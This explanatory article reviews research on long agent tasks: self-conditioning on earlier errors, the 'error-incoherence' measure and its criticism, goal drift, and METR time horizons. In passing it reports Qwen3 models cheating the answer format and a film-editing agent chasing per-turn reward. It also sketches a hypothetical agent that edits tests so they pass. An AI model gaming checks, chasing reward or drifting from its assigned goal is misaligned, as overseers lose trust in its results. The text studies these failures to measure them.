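To separate the effect of length from that of self-conditioning, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and always measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone had some effect, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy in all these models, including the largest. This is strong evidence for self-conditioning, because the experimenters changed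 the errors directly instead of waiting for the models to make them.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing a pattern, or that it may help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step, without such training, didn't remove the effect.

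Two other remedies had mixed results. Telling the model to recheck its total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner. Showing the model only its most recent turns also improved performance. That works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is rarely true of a software project.

Self-conditioning may also affect more realistic agents. Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed attempts and judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, since an agent that repeats a mistake may lack the ability to do anything else.

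### The same work in more or fewer turns

One experiment in the paper comes close to testing step size directly. It kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many words the model received in each turn. If the number of words per turn made no difference, success would have been the same at every setting.

Success varied, but without a consistent pattern. Qwen3-32B did worse when the work was spread over many small turns. Gemma3-12B did best with either very small or very large turns and failed badly in between. Sinha and colleagues conclude that Gemma struggles when the number of turns and the work per turn are both fairly high. Qwen also used more tokens when there were more turns, which the researchers interpret as overthinking.

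The test leaves out feedback on mistakes, one of the main reasons to prefer short steps. After each turn the model receives more words without learning whether its total is right. A coding agent that runs the tests after every edit can find a mistake before building on it, so its best step size could be quite different. Two models on one artificial task are also too few to support a general rule.

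Larger turns hurt models that couldn't reason in writing. With thinking switched off, all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models failed when they received two words per turn instead of one, although the simple model predicts only a small drop. Qwen3 models sometimes cheated by writing a calculation such as "39 + 51 = 90" where only the total belonged. With thinking or step-by-step reasoning switched on, every model could handle two words per turn.

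Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six. Among thinking models available in 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would be making about one mistake per 10,000 additions.

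A thinking model can divide a large turn into smaller pieces itself, so the size of a turn limits it less. This may also explain why no single turn size was best for every model in the fixed-total experiment, since each model could spend a different amount of reasoning on the same turn.

### Do separate attempts fail in the same way?

An agent can also be inconsistent between attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times and asked how much of its error came from disagreement between runs. They split the error into two parts,

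$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence over a set of questions $q_i$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}.$$

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

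The Brier score, one of the error measures in the paper, makes this easy to calculate. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gives to each option and the correct values, 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Suppose a model always commits to a single option, and A is correct:

| Answers over many runs | Error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
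| Always B | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A 10%, B 90% | 1.8 | 0.18 | 10% |
| A 50%, B 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the last row is the most reliable of the four and has the highest error-incoherence. A model can make fewer errors while its error-incoherence rises, because the measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, not their number.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. The tasks included GPQA and MMLU (multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge), SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software) and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. On SWE-bench, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and calculated bias and variance from the results.

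Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. The trend held for counts of actions, reasoning tokens and all output tokens.

Difficulty could explain much of this, because models reason longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong. On easy questions, the few errors might be misunderstandings that the model repeats every time, while on hard ones it may be guessing.

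### Comparing attempts at the same question

To compare shorter and longer attempts at the same question, Hägele and colleagues split each question's attempts at the median amount of reasoning. For SWE-bench, they split each task's attempts by number of actions. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves had similar accuracy.

This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer in attempts where it is already uncertain between answers. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation, that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one. This would be a property of the question, whichever model answered it.

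The paper's own test of reasoning budgets is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning simply causes more incoherence. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Making a model reason for longer is therefore different from selecting the attempts in which it happened to do so.

No experiment in the paper changed the size of a step. An agent that takes 40 actions to fix a bug may be splitting the same repair into smaller steps than an agent that takes 20, or it may be trying several repairs and undoing them. Counting actions doesn't distinguish these cases. A test of step size would keep the tools and task the same but let the agent run one, five or 20 commands per turn.

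This would be even easier to try on the paper's artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Each move in the training data had a fixed length of 0.005, and the trained models then made 2,048 moves on their own. Error-incoherence rose over those moves, though it levelled off for smaller models once they got stuck. As model size increased, the models improved faster at heading for the right point on average than at arriving there consistently. Training the models on moves twice as long, and having them make half as many, would show how much of the rise came from the number of moves and how much from the distance.

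Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed about the same. Agents can seldom use this method directly, because an action such as sending an email can't be undone and averaged with another attempt.

### Criticism of the word "incoherence"

An earlier abstract of the paper called the measure "incoherence". RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this invites readers to confuse a narrow statistical ratio with the everyday meaning of the word. A model with very little variance and even less bias would count as highly incoherent, even though it hardly ever fails. RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed and don't support conclusions about superintelligent systems, but accepts that the paper could honestly have reported that the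 measure rises with task length.

The research team conceded part of this. In one reply under the post, they proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and listed two other kinds of coherence that the study hadn't measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within one attempt resemble each other. In another reply, they apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. The revised blog post and the current paper use "error-incoherence" and describe its relationship with model size as inconsistent.

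The team stood by the result on length, which it calls its "most robust finding" in the revised post. In its reply, the team also defended the measure's relevance to safety, arguing that if a model's failures are mostly variance, any wrong goal it pursues is unlikely to be the same across instances or over time. The measure supports the claim about instances, at least where the outcomes are well defined, but not the claim about time, because it compares only the final results of separate attempts and doesn't track whether the agent changed its aim during one of them.

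### Keeping to one goal

An agent can be coherent in three ways. It can finish a task without error, get the same result each time it tries, or keep to one goal from beginning to end. Gradually adopting a different goal is called goal drift.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug without changing the tests, but by turn 40 it is editing the tests so that they pass. If it ends up with the same edited tests in every run, its error-incoherence is 0, despite the drift. An agent that chose a different wrong aim at the start of each run and kept it throughout would have high error-incoherence but no drift.

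Sinha and colleagues found a small failure of this third kind while preparing their experiments. They told ordinary models to reason step by step before each answer. When the history contained the models' earlier answers but not their reasoning, the models stopped reasoning after a few turns, even though the instruction was still there. They seemed to follow the pattern of their past answers instead. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the history solved the problem.

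This suggests one way step size could affect goal drift. Dividing a task into more turns gives the model more examples of its own behaviour to imitate, and the original instruction becomes a smaller part of what it reads. Fewer, larger turns would weaken these effects but give the user fewer chances to notice a change and repeat the instruction. All of this is plausible, but the running-total experiments don't measure any of it, because the goal never competes with another.

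Some behaviour that looks like drift has a different cause. The film-editing agent kept inspecting footage until its budget ran out, but it had learned from a reward for each turn, so it may have been pursuing that reward consistently. An agent that discounts once per action can also seem to change its preferences when its actions become longer or shorter, although its preferences per decision stay the same.

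A test of goal drift would have to tell these cases apart. Researchers could give an agent a goal and then, at the start and at several later points in a long task, offer it the same choices between that goal and an easier or more rewarding one. They would need the choices at the start to find out whether the agent had ever preferred the assigned goal. Repeating the test with the same total work in fewer, larger turns would show whether step size affected drift.

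### Measuring length in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, not by how many steps an agent takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to the agent's results on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

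Regrouping an agent's steps doesn't change the length of a task when length is measured by the time a human programmer would need. If length were counted in commands or turns, the same *ProgramBench* program would be a long task for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which worked through hundreds of commands, and a short one for GPT 5.4, which wrote nearly all its code at once.

METR also requires a task to be one connected piece of work. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Sinha and colleagues' long sums would probably also fail this requirement, because several people could each add up part of the list. GPT-5's 2,176 additions and its METR horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes therefore measure different abilities.

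METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. She warns against taking the second figure literally because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May 2026, it cautioned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

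*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November, includes much longer tasks. It also tests judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks with automatic checks may therefore not carry over to work where success is harder to define.

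Measurements of human time are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different treatments of the human data changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

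An extra hour of human work also doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding also conflicts with a constant error rate per minute of human work. If an agent had a 1% chance of failing in each minute, it would complete 98% of 2-minute tasks but only 74% of 30-minute ones.

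METR's results for GPT-5 differ from the simple model of compounding errors in another way. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If every task near GPT-5's horizon were a series of independent risks with a 50% chance of success overall, only about 3% of those tasks would have the same result in all six runs. But among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The remaining third had mixed results.

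If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on that mixed third, its error-incoherence on these tasks would be about 17%, counting only whether each attempt passed or failed. That figure could greatly understate its inconsistency, because two attempts count as the same failure even if one crashes immediately and the other nearly works. But it suggests that many of GPT-5's failures depended on what the task required, not just on how many chances it had to make a mistake.
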